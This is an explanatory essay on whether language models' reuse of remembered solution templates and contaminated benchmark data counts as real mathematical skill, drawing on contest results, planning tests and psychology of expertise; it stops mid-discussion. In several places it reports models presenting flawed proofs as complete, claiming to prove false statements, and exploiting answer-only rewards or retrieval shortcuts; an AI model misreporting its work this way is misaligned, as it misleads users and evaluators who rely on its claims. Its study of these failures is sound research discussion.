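# Whether recalled solution templates count as genuine mathematical skill

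## Solution templates, techniques and remembered problems

Large language models are programs that learn patterns from very large amounts of text and then write new text. The best of them now reach gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a yearly contest of six proof problems for secondary-school students. They also work through open research questions, so quickly that the mathematician Terence Tao, in a comment that Simon Willison (2026) reproduced, warned that good open problems may become scarce. On many problems, these systems plainly reuse methods from their training data.

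People disagree about whether that reuse counts as mathematical skill. Sceptics hold that a solver who fills in a stored pattern has shown memory rather than mathematics. Tao leans that way in *I doubt that anything resembling genuine AGI is within reach*. He credits current systems with a valuable "general cleverness" that falls short of intelligence, partly because their methods may be "traceable back to similar tricks found in an AI's training data". Others reply that human contestants also spend years training on patterns and their medals still count, so mathematical skill may simply be a large, well-organised stock of patterns. A middle position holds that patterns are easy to learn and the skill lies in seeing which one fits and altering it when it doesn't quite. The disagreement is partly about facts and partly about what "skill" means.

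Here, a solution template is a stored pattern of solution steps with open slots that a solver can fill in for any problem of a given type. A technique is a method that can be used across problem types and topics. Examples are double counting (counting the same collection in two ways and equating the results) and the pigeonhole principle (if there are more objects than boxes to put them in, some box must hold at least two).

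### How a model acquires its methods

Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, give the standard sequence for training a language model as pretraining, then fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning. In pretraining, the model processes an enormous body of text and adjusts its parameters, the numbers inside it, to better predict each next token. That text includes worked solutions, so predicting it well includes predicting the next line of a solution.

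Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, gave each of two models 40 factual questions and 40 simple mathematical ones, and estimated how strongly each of 5 million sampled pretraining documents had influenced each response. The answer appeared among the 500 most influential documents for 55% of the factual questions with the smaller model and 30% with the larger, but almost never for the mathematical questions. A document that influenced one question about the slope of a line tended to influence the other slope questions too, and the top-ranked documents often showed how to compute a slope in formulas or code, which looks like a template forming. The questions were very easy, though (two-step arithmetic, slopes, linear equations), so this is weak evidence about olympiad problems.

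Commercial laboratories publish little about their training data, but Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (*Olmo 3*, 2025) released the data and training code for every stage of Olmo 3, a family of open models. After pretraining on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, they added a shorter stage, midtraining, on 100 billion tokens of selected material. Part of this material came from MATH, a standard collection of competition-style problems. For each of its 7,500 training problems, they generated 100 similar problems with solutions, much as someone would do to teach solution templates. In a small trial, this material raised the model's score on the MATH benchmark by 13.2 percentage points.

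Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on chosen examples, in this case worked solutions with the reasoning written out. One mathematical collection in the Olmo 3 fine-tuning set has about 750,000 entries. Another model wrote the solutions, and the same problem can appear up to sixteen times with different solutions.

In reinforcement learning, the model tries problems, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. For mathematics, the Olmo 3 score is 1 if the final answer matches the reference answer and 0 otherwise, so a lucky guess, a recalled answer and a sound derivation all earn the same reward. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) describes an alternative for proofs, in which a second model trained to find faults in arguments judges the proof itself.

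Researchers disagree about what reinforcement learning, the last stage of training, adds. Some think it only sharpens patterns from earlier stages, while others think it combines old skills into new ones. Shen and colleagues tested this in chess, where they controlled all the training data and could check every move. On easy puzzles, reinforcement learning mostly strengthened correct moves that the fine-tuned model already preferred. On hard puzzles, it made correct moves that had been nearly absent more common, but it also strengthened some wrong moves. Each account therefore seems to be right about part of chess. Their follow-up in mathematics looked at how scores grew with training, so the question remains open there.

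### How contestants acquire theirs

Human contestants train in a similar way, but on far fewer problems. They work through past papers from their own and other countries and study the official solutions to the problems they couldn't solve. Coaches and training books group problems by method and name the methods. Vieta jumping, for example, is a way of passing from one whole-number solution of a quadratic equation to a smaller one. It became widely known after a notoriously hard problem at the 1988 IMO, and contestants now learn it as a standard tool. Naming a trick makes it easier to remember and to look for. Good coaches also teach when a trick is worth trying, which is harder to write down.

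Google DeepMind (2025) prepared its IMO system in a way that a coach would recognise. It gave its Gemini model a curated collection of high-quality solutions and added general hints on IMO problems to the instructions. It is doubtful how much this mattered: The Decoder cites the DeepMind researcher Vinay Ramasesh as saying that a version with no access to IMO tasks and no IMO-specific instructions could still get the same gold-medal score. (That is an employee's remark and not a published experiment.)

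The difference in quantity is harder to dismiss. A keen contestant might work through a few thousand problems before an IMO, while the Olmo 3 team generated 750,000 variants from MATH alone. Training on that many problems makes it much more likely that any given test problem closely resembles one in the training data.

### Contamination

Contamination is the presence of test problems, or close copies of them, in a model's training data, but papers differ on what counts as close. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) includes paraphrases, translations and derivative discussions of a test item. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) call a training example a semantic duplicate if learning to solve it suffices to solve the test item, however different the wording. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented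 Education* (2026) goes further and extends the concern to any "semantically neighboring information" sufficient to point toward the right answer. By that standard, reading a chapter on the pigeonhole principle would contaminate a student for many pigeonhole problems. The broad definitions address a real problem, since a reworded copy can be as useful as the original, but the broadest also cover ordinary study.

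Close copies are also hard to remove. Filters typically look for shared runs of text. The filter for Olmo 3's later training stages, for example, drops a training example if it contains at least half of a test item's eight-token sequences. Spiesberger and colleagues ran several published filters on semantic duplicates they had found for two programming benchmarks, and no single filter removed more than 6.5% of them. These duplicates were mostly programming exercises, but nothing about the filters suggests they would do much better on a math problem retold with a new story.

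Contamination can raise scores. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) compares versions of one small model. A version fine-tuned on 15,000 clean examples averaged 42.5% on six benchmarks, while a version fine-tuned on 10,000 clean examples plus three copies of all six benchmarks averaged 53.3%. On the 2025 AIME, an American contest with numerical answers, the clean version scored 21.7% and the contaminated version 40.0%. But the contaminated version still got most of the AIME problems wrong after training on them three times. A version trained on 1.2 million clean examples alone scored 60%.

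Ettinger and colleagues found that GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, had leaked in its entirety into their midtraining data. Their model scored better on it after they removed the leaked problems, probably because the leaked copies were in a different format from the test. By contrast, *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) examines reports that some models improved at mathematics even under random rewards. The gains appeared mainly with the Qwen2.5 models on well-known benchmarks, and the paper's analysis points to contamination of those benchmarks as a reason to distrust the results. Contamination makes specific recall possible, meaning the reproduction of the answer or solution to one particular problem from training, but it does not show that such recall occurred.

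### A ladder from recall to judgement

There are several levels between repeating a number and doing mathematics. The lowest is the remembered answer, where the solver has met this exact problem before and reproduces the result. The next is the remembered solution, where the solver reproduces the steps as well. Both are specific recall, since what the solver remembers is for that one problem.

A template with slots is more general than a remembered problem. *Reforming the Mechanism* (2026) describes an unusually clear example, a collection of problem templates called TemplateGSM. The language model GPT-4 wrote 7,473 templates, and filling their slots produced about 7.47 million grade-school problems with checkable solutions. In one template, a person sells some number of items to friends in April and another number in May. In the filled-in version, Rosy Plascencia sells 238 air fryers and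 then 119. A solver with the matching solution template only has to take the numbers from the problem and put them in the slots.

A technique ranks above a template because it works on problems that share no surface features and no fixed sequence of steps. Judgement about which technique to use ranks highest. It includes the applicability check, which tests whether a problem meets the conditions a template requires. Developers train models for this judgement too. For example, some of the Olmo 3 midtraining data consists of exercises built from problems annotated with a classification, possible approaches and common pitfalls. It is not obvious whether a model trained this way, or a well-coached teenager, acquires judgement or another layer of templates about when to use templates.

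Remembered problems, solution templates and techniques are points on a scale. A template with enough slots is hard to distinguish from a technique, and the same solver can use techniques in algebra but rely on remembered problems in geometry. People disagree about where on the scale skill begins. Much testing takes place around the middle, with problems built from templates. In *Mathematical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, a survey of about 120 studies, Amjad, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) complain that many datasets rely on stable problem templates and so encourage pattern recognition.

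### One example on every rung

A constructed example is to count the integers from 1 to 100 that are divisible by 2 or 5. There are 50 multiples of 2 and 20 multiples of 5. Adding these counts the 10 multiples of 10 twice, so the answer is 50 + 20 − 10 = 60.

Now change the numbers. How many integers from 1 to 1000 are divisible by 3 or 7? The same steps give 333 + 142 − 47 = 428, where 47 is the number of multiples of 21. A memory of "60", or of the line "50 + 20 − 10", is useless here, but a template does the job:

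$$\lfloor N/a \rfloor + \lfloor N/b \rfloor - \lfloor N/ab \rfloor,$$

with slots for $N$, $a$ and $b$, and with the brackets meaning "round down". A small change that leaves the original method valid is a simple perturbation. *Putnam-AXIOM* (2025) makes changes of this sort, to variables, constants and phrasing, in problems from the Putnam, a university contest.

In the next problem, the method is harder to recognize. Each of four letters has its own addressed envelope. In how many ways can someone put one letter in each envelope so that no letter is in its own? The template doesn't fit because the problem doesn't involve divisibility. But the idea behind the template, inclusion–exclusion, still applies: you add up the cases, subtract what you counted twice, and add back what you then subtracted too often.

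Four letters can go into four envelopes, one in each, in 24 ways. Fixing one letter in its own envelope leaves 6 arrangements, and there are 4 choices of letter, giving 24. Fixing two leaves 2 arrangements for each of 6 pairs, giving 12. Fixing three leaves 1 for each of 4 triples, giving 4, and fixing all four leaves 1. So 24 − 12 + 4 − 1 = 15 arrangements have at least one letter in the right envelope, and 24 − 15 = 9 have none.

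Finally, the template gives the wrong answer when the question is how many integers from 1 to 100 are divisible by 4 or 6. Applying it means multiplying 4 by 6 and subtracting the 4 multiples of 24, which gives 25 + 16 − 4 = 37. But the numbers divisible by both 4 and 6 are the multiples of 12. There are 8 of those, so the right answer is 25 + 16 − 8 = 33.

The template failed because 4 and 6 share a factor. For pairs such as 2 and 5 or 3 and 7, the product equals the least common multiple, so a solver who has practised only on such pairs has never had to learn which to use. A hard perturbation is a small change to a problem's wording that makes the original method fail. Whether the 4-or-6 question is a hard perturbation depends on the solver's method. The template above fails on it, but the question is routine for someone who asks which numbers were counted twice.

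| What the solver has | 2 or 5, to 100 | 3 or 7, to 1000 | 4 or 6, to 100 | Four letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remembered answer | 60 | no help | no help | no help |
| Remembered solution | 60 | no help | no help | no help |
| Template with slots | 60 | 428 | 37 (wrong) | does not fit |
| Technique (inclusion–exclusion) | 60 | 428 | 33 | 9, given a hint to use it |
| Judgement as well | 60 | 428 | 33 | 9, without a hint |

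Every row has 60 in its first column, so a correct answer to the 2-or-5 question does not show which rung produced it. The table also leaves out some routes to 60. For example, a number qualifies exactly when its last digit is 0, 2, 4, 5, 6 or 8, so six in every ten numbers qualify. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) makes the general point that, for many purposes, how a model reaches an answer matters as much as whether the answer is right. Asking to see the working is of limited help, because a remembered solution includes its working.

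The other three questions do separate the rungs, provided that the solver has not seen them before. By the functional definition that Spiesberger and colleagues use, having the 3-or-7 question in a model's training data would contaminate the 2-or-5 question, because learning to solve one is enough to solve the other. A teacher would call the 3-or-7 question an exercise. Mathematicians have posed versions of the envelope question since the early eighteenth century, and many textbooks give the answer for four letters, so even a correct 9 may come from the bottom rung.

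## The view that recalled templates undermine claims of skill

Most people who hold this view accept that AI systems solve hard problems. They object to concluding from the solutions that the systems are intelligent, that they reason, or that they would do as well on other kinds of problems. Terence Tao, Subbarao Kambhampati and François Chollet are among the best-known sceptics, though they don't all object to the same conclusion.

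### Cleverness without intelligence

In his December 2025 post, Tao defined "general cleverness" as the ability to solve broad classes of complex problems by somewhat ad hoc means. These include reusing tricks from training data, luck, brute-force computation, and methods that are fallible or that nobody can interpret. He thought such means could succeed at more and more tasks, especially when strict checking filters out bad attempts, but he would not call the result intelligence. He compared the let-down of learning how such a solution was found to that of learning how a magician does a trick, when awe fades or turns into technical respect.

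In people, cleverness and intelligence tend to go together, so when a teenager solves five IMO problems, we can reasonably infer a good deal else about her. Tao thinks the two are much less correlated in AI tools, which developers often optimize for cleverness. If he is right, we can infer less from the same score about a model than about a person.

Tao's post, a few paragraphs long, gives no test for telling cleverness from intelligence. His distinction depends on how a system gets its results, so a higher success rate could not refute it. His later remarks are consistent with calling the tools clever rather than intelligent. OpenAI, which has an obvious interest in the matter, described him in March 2026 as using AI for more mathematical tasks than a year earlier, while the tools stayed unreliable in some directions. By September, in a comment that Willison quotes, he was complaining that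 even a rumour that someone is working on a problem can trigger a massive AI-powered effort to "flatten" it.

### Approximate retrieval

In *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?* (2024), Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, gave a more specific account of how language models retrieve answers. Unlike a database, which returns a stored record exactly, a language model builds its answer word by word from learned probabilities, so the answer can resemble many stored items without copying any of them. Kambhampati calls this "universal approximate retrieval". It doesn't require exact recall, and he thinks models have almost as much trouble memorizing whole answers as people do. Filling in a solution template would be a clear case of approximate retrieval.

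He doesn't object to patterns themselves, but he says that finding a shortcut isn't reasoning unless the solver can also establish from first principles that it is correct. He admits that it is hard to tell memory from problem-solving in people too. The interview question "Why are manhole covers round?" may have revealed something about the first candidate who heard it, but now it mostly shows who has studied the question bank.

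To test his account, Kambhampati's group looked for a change that would hamper retrieval and leave the problem no harder. They used Blocksworld, a standard planning exercise in which the solver moves blocks into a target arrangement, and disguised the names of the objects and actions. This is a simple perturbation, because any method that really plans still works, and ordinary planning programs had no trouble with it. Kambhampati, Stechly and Valmeekam (2025), in *(How) Do Reasoning Models Reason?*, give results on 600 problems of each kind, both for older language models and for "reasoning models", which developers train to write out long intermediate working before they answer:

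| Model | Ordinary names, solved of 600 | Disguised names, solved of 600 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 210 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 376 | 5 |
| o1-preview (reasoning model) | 587 | 317 |
| DeepSeek R1 (reasoning model) | 582 | 256 |

The older models performed almost exactly as the retrieval account predicts. The reasoning models did much better, and Kambhampati and his co-authors called them a clear step up. They also revised the account to say that because reinforcement learning rewards attempts that pass a check, work that once required generating and testing candidates becomes part of generation itself. They describe this as "iteratively compiling reasoning into retrieval". They found that the models still struggled with larger problems and confidently gave plans for problems with no solution. They wrote that "the jury is still out" on whether the new models had moved beyond approximate retrieval.

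Kambhampati's view has changed little since. In Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026), he placed reasoning models "somewhere in the middle" between pattern matching and reasoning, but closer to pattern matching. He also doubts that the steps a model writes out show how it reached its answer. When his lab replaced correct steps with incorrect or irrelevant text, performance on a formal reasoning task did not get worse. If that result holds more widely, a fluent derivation is poor evidence that the model derived its answer.

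### Skill bought with data

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), written before any of these systems existed, Chollet distinguishes skill, or how well a system performs a task, from intelligence, or how efficiently it acquires skill. Measuring that efficiency requires accounting for what the system knew at the start, how much experience it had, and how far the new tasks differ from the old ones. He argues that with unlimited experience, a system can show high skill at any number of tasks while hardly generalizing at all. We therefore can't infer much about intelligence from a score unless we know the system's prior knowledge and experience. By this measure, a contestant and a model trained on far more problems are not equally intelligent, even if they get the same score.

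By Chollet's definitions, a system that wins medals is skilled at contests, and the open question is how efficiently it could become skilled at something else. Readers have also questioned whether efficiency is the right thing to measure. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a discussion in dialogue form, accepts efficient learning as a sign of intelligence but doubts that it captures the whole intuitive notion.

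It is hard to build a test that models can't pass simply by training on more data. Chollet's ARC-AGI benchmarks consist of puzzles that are easy for people and designed to resist memorization. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) agrees that adding training data is a poor way to meet his criterion, but warns that the benchmarks may measure aptitude for only one class of puzzle. Models may also find shortcuts in carefully designed tests. Quanta Magazine describes a study by Melanie Mitchell's group at the Santa Fe Institute in which reasoning models did very well on analogy-like visual puzzles by using surface-level shortcuts.

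I would qualify Chollet's argument by adding that, in mathematics, learning efficiency matters most where examples are scarce. A laboratory that can generate a million practice problems in elementary number theory may not care how inefficient the learning was, but it can't generate that many for a field in which only a few people have worked.

### The argument in premises

The sceptical case against contest scores comes down to this:

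1. To claim that a solver has mathematical skill is to claim that it can solve problems it has not seen.
2. A large enough store of templates produces high contest scores without that ability.
3. So high contest scores do not support the claim.

The first premise is about what "skill" means, and nearly everyone accepts some form of it, since nobody credits a student for memorizing an answer key. But a template solves unseen problems of its own type, as when the formula for counting multiples of 2 or 5 also worked for 3 or 7. The sceptic therefore has to limit the premise to unseen problems that the stored templates don't cover. Anyone who thinks human skill is itself a stock of patterns will reject that restriction.

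The second premise is the empirical one. It is trivially true that some imaginable store of templates would be enough, but the argument needs the stores in actual models to cover most of the problems in actual contests. Call the share of a set of problems that a solver's templates can solve its template coverage, $c$. If the solver gets every covered problem right and a fraction $q$ of the others, its expected score is

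$$S = c + (1-c)\,q.$$

Two solvers can get the same contest score even if only one of them can solve problems without a template. Suppose the first has templates for 80% of the problems and can't solve any others, so $c = 0.8$, $q = 0$ and the score is 80%. The second has templates for only 40% but solves two-thirds of the rest, which also gives 0.4 + 0.6 × 2/3 = 80%. On a new set of problems where each solver's templates cover only 10%, the first would score 10% and the second 70%.

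The sceptic's conclusion is still too strong as it stands. A high score is evidence of ability beyond templates to the extent that a solver with only templates would have been unlikely to get it. A score of 80% is very good evidence if templates cover a fifth of the contest, but almost worthless if they cover nearly all of it. So the sceptic needs to estimate how much of the contest templates cover, which is hard to do for a commercial model with secret training data.

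### The evidence of early 2025

In the spring of 2025, sceptics could point to more concrete evidence. Models were then scoring about as well as top human contestants on contests with numerical answers, and *Proof or Bluff?* (Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) tested whether they could also write proofs. The researchers used the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO), which require full proofs, and ran the first models within hours of the problems' release. Each model attempted each problem four times. The four graders had all been members of national IMO teams or had reached the final stage of selection, and two of them independently marked each solution out of 7.

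Petrov and colleagues posted the first version on 27 March 2025. None of the six models it covered (o3-mini, o1-pro, DeepSeek R1, QwQ-32B, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) scored above 5%. They later added five more. A May update of DeepSeek R1 scored highest, with 12.6 points out of 42 (30%), followed by Gemini 2.5 Pro with 10.3, o3 with 9.1 and o4-mini with 8.0. The other seven models scored under 5% and produced one perfect solution in 168 attempts. Of the top four, only Gemini 2.5 Pro was released before the problems were public, so we can't rule out contamination for the other three.

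In their failed solutions, models repeatedly called crucial steps "trivial" and skipped them, or checked a few small cases and asserted the general result. They often tried the same wrong approach in all four attempts. One model, QwQ, correctly worked out that every even number satisfied the condition in problem 5, then gave the single number 2 as its final answer.

This is good evidence that numerical scores had overstated what the models could do, but weaker evidence about templates. Petrov and colleagues trace the QwQ error to reinforcement learning that rewards a clearly marked final answer. A model that was never rewarded for a complete proof might write bad proofs regardless of how it finds its ideas.

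*Brains vs. Bytes* (Mahdavi, Daliri and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger test in the same season, with 455 problems from the 2009 to 2023 IMO shortlists, the pools from which each year's six problems come. Seven evaluators judged solutions by five models. Each evaluator was a former national olympiad medallist or had, or was working towards, a relevant doctorate. DeepSeek R1 did best, with 3.8% of its solutions correct, followed by o3-mini with 3.3% and o1 with 1.9%, while o1-mini and Gemini 2.0 had none.

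Where a problem had a definite final answer, the models often found it. DeepSeek R1 gave the right answer 63.2% of the time, but none of those answers came with a fully correct solution. For o3-mini, 48.3% of answers were right, and 14.3% of those had a correct solution behind them. (Figures like 14.3%, which is one in seven, suggest that these subsets were small.) Mahdavi and colleagues concluded that correct answers often came from pattern recognition or heuristic shortcuts. One of their examples asks for all functions $f$ satisfying

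$$f(x^2 - y^2) = x f(x) - y f(y).$$

The model tries $f(x) = kx$, confirms that it works and stops. The answer is right, but the solution omits the hard part, which is showing that no other function works.

The models were no better at checking solutions than at producing them. DeepSeek R1 accepted 48% of correct solutions and 43% of solutions with obvious fallacies. When each model had to pick the valid solution from a pair, accuracy ranged from 46% to 57%, compared with 50% for guessing. By Kambhampati's standard, this failure to check matters more than the low scores for producing solutions, because it means the models could not establish that their own hunches were correct.

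But guessing a simple function and testing it is what a student does when she has no template to recall. The shortlist problems had been public for years, with solutions on a popular website, and Mahdavi and colleagues thought it quite likely that the models had trained on them. If exposure to a problem were enough for a model to reproduce its solution, the scores should have been far higher. *Brains vs. Bytes* therefore supports the claim that models can reach right answers through bad reasoning, but it is also some evidence against the claim that they were recalling solutions.

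### How far later models overtook these results

After those low scores, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each scored 35 out of 42 at the July 2025 IMO, enough for gold, with complete proofs in ordinary language. The IMO's own graders marked Google DeepMind's solutions, while OpenAI hired its own judges. Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren’t Impressed* still claimed after the contest that a reasoning model was as likely to produce an argument that merely sounds logical as a genuine proof. That is no longer a fair description of the best systems.

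*Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), from the research group behind *Proof or Bluff?*, reports that GPT-5.5, the strongest model it tested, scored 98% on the 2026 USAMO. A jury of language models marked the solutions first, and people then reviewed every one. The average across all the group's benchmarks rose from 45% to 84% in a year, though some of the underlying scores are estimates because running every model on every test would cost too much. The 5% figure is therefore badly out of date as a description of current models.

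The new scores show that language models can write olympiad proofs, but they don't settle the second premise, because a sceptic can reply that the models now have templates for proofs too. That reply is a serious hypothesis, rather than an excuse, only if the sceptic can say what evidence would count against it.

### Whether the claim can be wrong

"It was in the training data" can be a charge of contamination, meaning that the model trained on the test problems. In principle, this is easy to refute by testing the model on problems that didn't exist when its training ended. *MathArena* (Balunović, Dekoninck et al., 2025) uses new contests because public test sets make it hard to separate reasoning from memorization. Google DeepMind's system took the 2025 IMO under the same conditions as the human contestants, so it can't have trained on that year's problems. An older problem with the same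 solution might still have been in its data, but someone would have to find it to support the charge.

The phrase can also mean that the data contained a template that fits the problem. This is harder to check, but Kambhampati's test with disguised names shows how to do it. His falsifiable prediction was right for GPT-4 and half right for o1-preview, which lost nearly half its successes when the names were disguised, though a true planner should have lost none. His revised account is easier to falsify than it might seem, because it implies that models will fail on problems much larger than those they trained on. It would become unfalsifiable only if Kambhampati explained every success on larger problems by saying that the model had compiled more.

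Experimenters can also interfere with retrieval directly. In *Reasoning or Retrieval?*, Wang and colleagues (2026) report that models can use retrieval as a shortcut to reward during training. They propose a training method that suppresses memorized content and say it improves reasoning that generalizes. If so, researchers can reduce retrieval and measure it.

Sometimes people who say a model recalled a solution mean only that something related was in its training data. No result could count against that claim, because every proof uses earlier mathematics. The sceptical view is useful only in versions that some possible result would contradict.

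### Whether the bar moves

Critics of the sceptics also complain that each time a model passes a test, the sceptics say some other test was the important one. In 2024 the sceptics objected that models couldn't handle renamed blocks, and in early 2025 that they couldn't write proofs. After models won gold medals, the objection was that contests aren't research. In May 2026, an OpenAI model solved the unit distance problem, a famous open question. Kambhampati told Quanta Magazine that "we are in wondrous times", but he kept his retrieval hypothesis.

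The psychologist and AI critic Gary Marcus is a good test of the complaint because he and the computer scientist Ernest Davis wrote about both 2025 contests at the time. After the IMO, they called the results "awfully impressive" in *DeepMind and OpenAI achieve IMO Gold. What does it all mean?*, but argued that the skills an olympiad tests are far from the most important ones in research. They dismissed as "pure fantasy" a forecast of world-class AI mathematicians within a year, and noted that an AI system had autonomously proved only one theorem of even middling importance, in 1996. The unit distance result came about ten months later. Solving one problem doesn't make an AI system a world-class mathematician, but their confidence in dismissing the forecast now looks misplaced.

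Davis and Marcus's earlier piece, *Reports of LLMs mastering math have been greatly exaggerated*, holds up better. Responding to the first version of *Proof or Bluff?*, they worried less about the low scores than about models presenting failed proofs as finished ones, whereas human contestants usually know when they haven't solved a problem. The challenge, they wrote, was to get the systems to say "I give up". They set that standard before the gold medals, and higher scores don't meet it. *Beyond Benchmarks* includes 87 research-level questions that test whether models reject false claims, and reports that models still frequently claim to prove false statements.

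Sceptics can also reply that the sequence from blocks to proofs to research combines tests set by different people, and that Chollet's definition hasn't changed since 2019. It is also normal to replace a test once solvers have trained for it. Olympiads set new problems every year, and *Beyond Benchmarks* retires its own tests when models saturate them. I think these replies answer much of the complaint, but sceptics still have to say in advance which result would change their minds. Davis and Marcus did that in the spring of 2025, but Tao didn't in his post.

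Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told Quanta Magazine that critics' earlier findings came from obsolete models, and that discussing what the systems can do is more productive than explaining their successes away. Mitchell counters in the same article that people want the right answer for the right reason so that they can trust the system. The reason doesn't affect the score in a contest that has already been marked, but it matters when nobody knows the answer to a problem, especially when the model presents its bad proofs as confidently as its good ones.

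## The view that recalled templates are what skill consists of

According to the parity argument, language models deserve the same credit for mathematical skill as competition contestants. Contestants train on patterns and use them to solve problems, and people generally take the medals they win as evidence of skill. Language models also train on patterns and use them to solve the same kinds of problems. Proponents accept most of what sceptics say about where a model's methods come from, but they deny that this counts against the model unless we are also willing to say that a well-trained teenager has no mathematical skill.

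The argument holds only if human skill consists largely of stored patterns, which psychologists have studied since the 1940s, and if models are doing the same thing as people. The main difficulty with the second claim is that models store much more than people do.

### What mathematicians and coaches say

George Pólya's *How to Solve It* (1945) is probably still the best-known guide to solving mathematical problems. Pólya advises students who are stuck to ask "Do you know a related problem?", and then whether its result or method would help with the new one. He also joked that a method is a device you have used twice, which fairly describes how a trick from one solution becomes a technique.

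Olympiad coaches teach on the same assumption. Arthur Engel, who trained the German IMO team, opened his book *Problem-Solving Strategies* with chapters on the invariance principle (looking for a quantity that no permitted move can change), colouring proofs, the extremal principle and the pigeonhole principle. A contestant who works through these chapters arrives at the exam with all four techniques ready to use, and nobody considers her medal less deserved because she learned them beforehand.

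Research mathematicians reuse tricks too. In his 1997 article *Ten Lessons I Wish I Had Been Taught*, Gian-Carlo Rota recalled an older number theorist who said that all of Paul Erdős's work could be "reduced" to a few tricks that Erdős used repeatedly. Sceptics now make a similar criticism of AI systems. The remark annoyed Rota, but he responded by pointing out that David Hilbert did the same. He had carefully read some of Hilbert's papers on invariant theory and found a few tricks used repeatedly to prove deep theorems. Rota also passed on the physicist Richard Feynman's advice on how to be a genius, which was to keep a dozen favourite problems in mind and test every new trick on each of them, because occasionally one would work and people would wonder how you did it.

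Rota meant to entertain as well as instruct, and he didn't count anybody's tricks. *Three Lessons I Wish I Had Never Been Taught by Gian-Carlo Rota* (1997), a letter to the same journal two months later, complained that naive young mathematicians might take some of his lessons seriously. If he was right that even Hilbert relied on a few tricks, then a mathematician can reuse tricks constantly and still be as good as Hilbert, which is what the parity argument needs. But then the number of tricks can't be what set Hilbert apart from his less gifted colleagues, who presumably had a few too. A defender of the view can answer that Hilbert's tricks rested on an enormous stock of smaller patterns, too ordinary to be called tricks. Most of the psychological research concerns these ordinary patterns.

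### Recognising the type of a problem

People with practice in school algebra often know what kind of problem they have before they finish reading it, as Hinsley, Hayes and Simon showed in 1977. Blessing and Ross (1994) summarise the result in *Problem Content Affects the Categorization and Solutions of Problems*: experienced solvers who had heard only an opening such as "A river steamer" could predict the substance of the rest. Chi, Feltovich and Glaser (1981) explain in *Categorization and Representation of Physics Problems by Experts and Novices* that the listener guesses the problem is about a current and may compare the trip upstream with the trip down. Psychologists call the knowledge behind such a guess a problem schema, which amounts to a solution template and the cues for recognising when to use it.

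Chi and her colleagues wanted to know which cues people use. They gave 24 mechanics problems from a standard textbook to eight advanced doctoral students in physics and eight undergraduates who had just finished a semester of mechanics. Each person sorted the problems by how they would solve them, without using pencil and paper. The groups made almost the same number of piles (8.4 on average for the doctoral students, 8.6 for the undergraduates) but put different problems in them. All eight undergraduates grouped two problems about rotating discs, and seven grouped two about blocks on an inclined plane. The doctoral students sorted by physical law. Six of them grouped two problems that looked nothing alike, because both can be solved using conservation of energy. The doctoral students also took longer (45 seconds a problem, compared with 30 for the undergraduates), so their sorting probably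 involved some analysis as well as recall.

For a second study, Chi and colleagues wrote 20 problems in which the objects and the relevant law varied separately. Two problems differed only in the final question. One beginner sorted entirely by appearance. He filed two problems under conservation of energy because their stories mentioned energy, although both needed conservation of momentum. A fourth-year undergraduate sorted by law but split the force problems by the objects in them. A graduate student sorted by law and misplaced four problems. A professor, who had already spent time working out how to solve the problems, disagreed with the researchers about one. With only one person at each level, the study is limited evidence for the steady progression these results seem to show.

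The beginners in the original study may not have been typical. In *Categorization of Mechanics Problems by Students in Large Introductory Physics Courses*, Mason and Singh ran a similar sorting task in three introductory classes, using some of the original problems, and report contrasting findings. The parity argument depends more on the experts. They had learned better categories than the beginners used, and each category came with its own method. This fits a template account of expertise, provided a cue can be as abstract as "energy is conserved here".

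Even well-trained people are influenced by the story a problem tells, which shouldn't matter to an expert with cues that abstract. Blessing and Ross tested former students of the Illinois Mathematics and Science Academy, who had a strong background in algebra. They wrote each problem in three versions with the same solution. One had the usual story for its type, one had a neutral story, and one had a story that normally goes with a different type, such as a problem about speed and distance retold as one about interest. Twelve people read the problems a phrase at a time and said what type they were, and another 24 solved them.

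| Story | Share of problem read before identifying its type | Type identified by the end, of 48 | Average score (0 to 1) | Minutes to reach an equation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual for the type | 29% | 48 | 0.73 | 1.06 |
| Neutral | 55% | 44 | 0.77 | 1.19 |
| Usual for another type | 79% | 35 | 0.64 | 1.63 |

Using the story as a cue makes sense because in school algebra the story usually predicts the method. It can also help with harder problems. When Blessing and Ross added irrelevant information to the problems, another 16 former students averaged 0.66 with the usual stories and 0.58 with neutral ones.

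A misleading story is a simple perturbation, since the original method still works. These solvers earned about a sixth fewer marks with a misleading story than with a neutral one. When Kambhampati's group disguised the names in its block puzzles, the number o1-preview solved fell by nearly half. The tasks are too different for the sizes of these drops to be compared. But skilled people also do worse when the surface of a problem changes, so such a drop can't by itself show that a model lacks skill.

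### Knowing a solution without noticing that it applies

Beginners in statistics and programming often use one worked example as a guide to the next problem, as Catrambone and Holyoak (1989) note, but people much less often apply a solution unprompted to a problem that is on a different topic and looks nothing like the first. The best-known evidence comes from *Analogical Problem Solving* (Gick and Holyoak, 1980), which used a puzzle by the psychologist Karl Duncker about a doctor who has to destroy a stomach tumour with rays. Rays strong enough to kill the tumour also kill the healthy tissue they pass through, and weaker rays harm neither. The solution is to aim several weak rays from different directions so that they meet at the tumour.

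Before trying the puzzle, students read about a general who wants to capture a fortress in the middle of a country. The roads to it have mines that a large force would set off but a small group would not. So he sends small groups down many roads at once, and they converge on the fortress. The story and the puzzle fit the same template, with the army or the rays in one slot and the fortress or the tumour in another.

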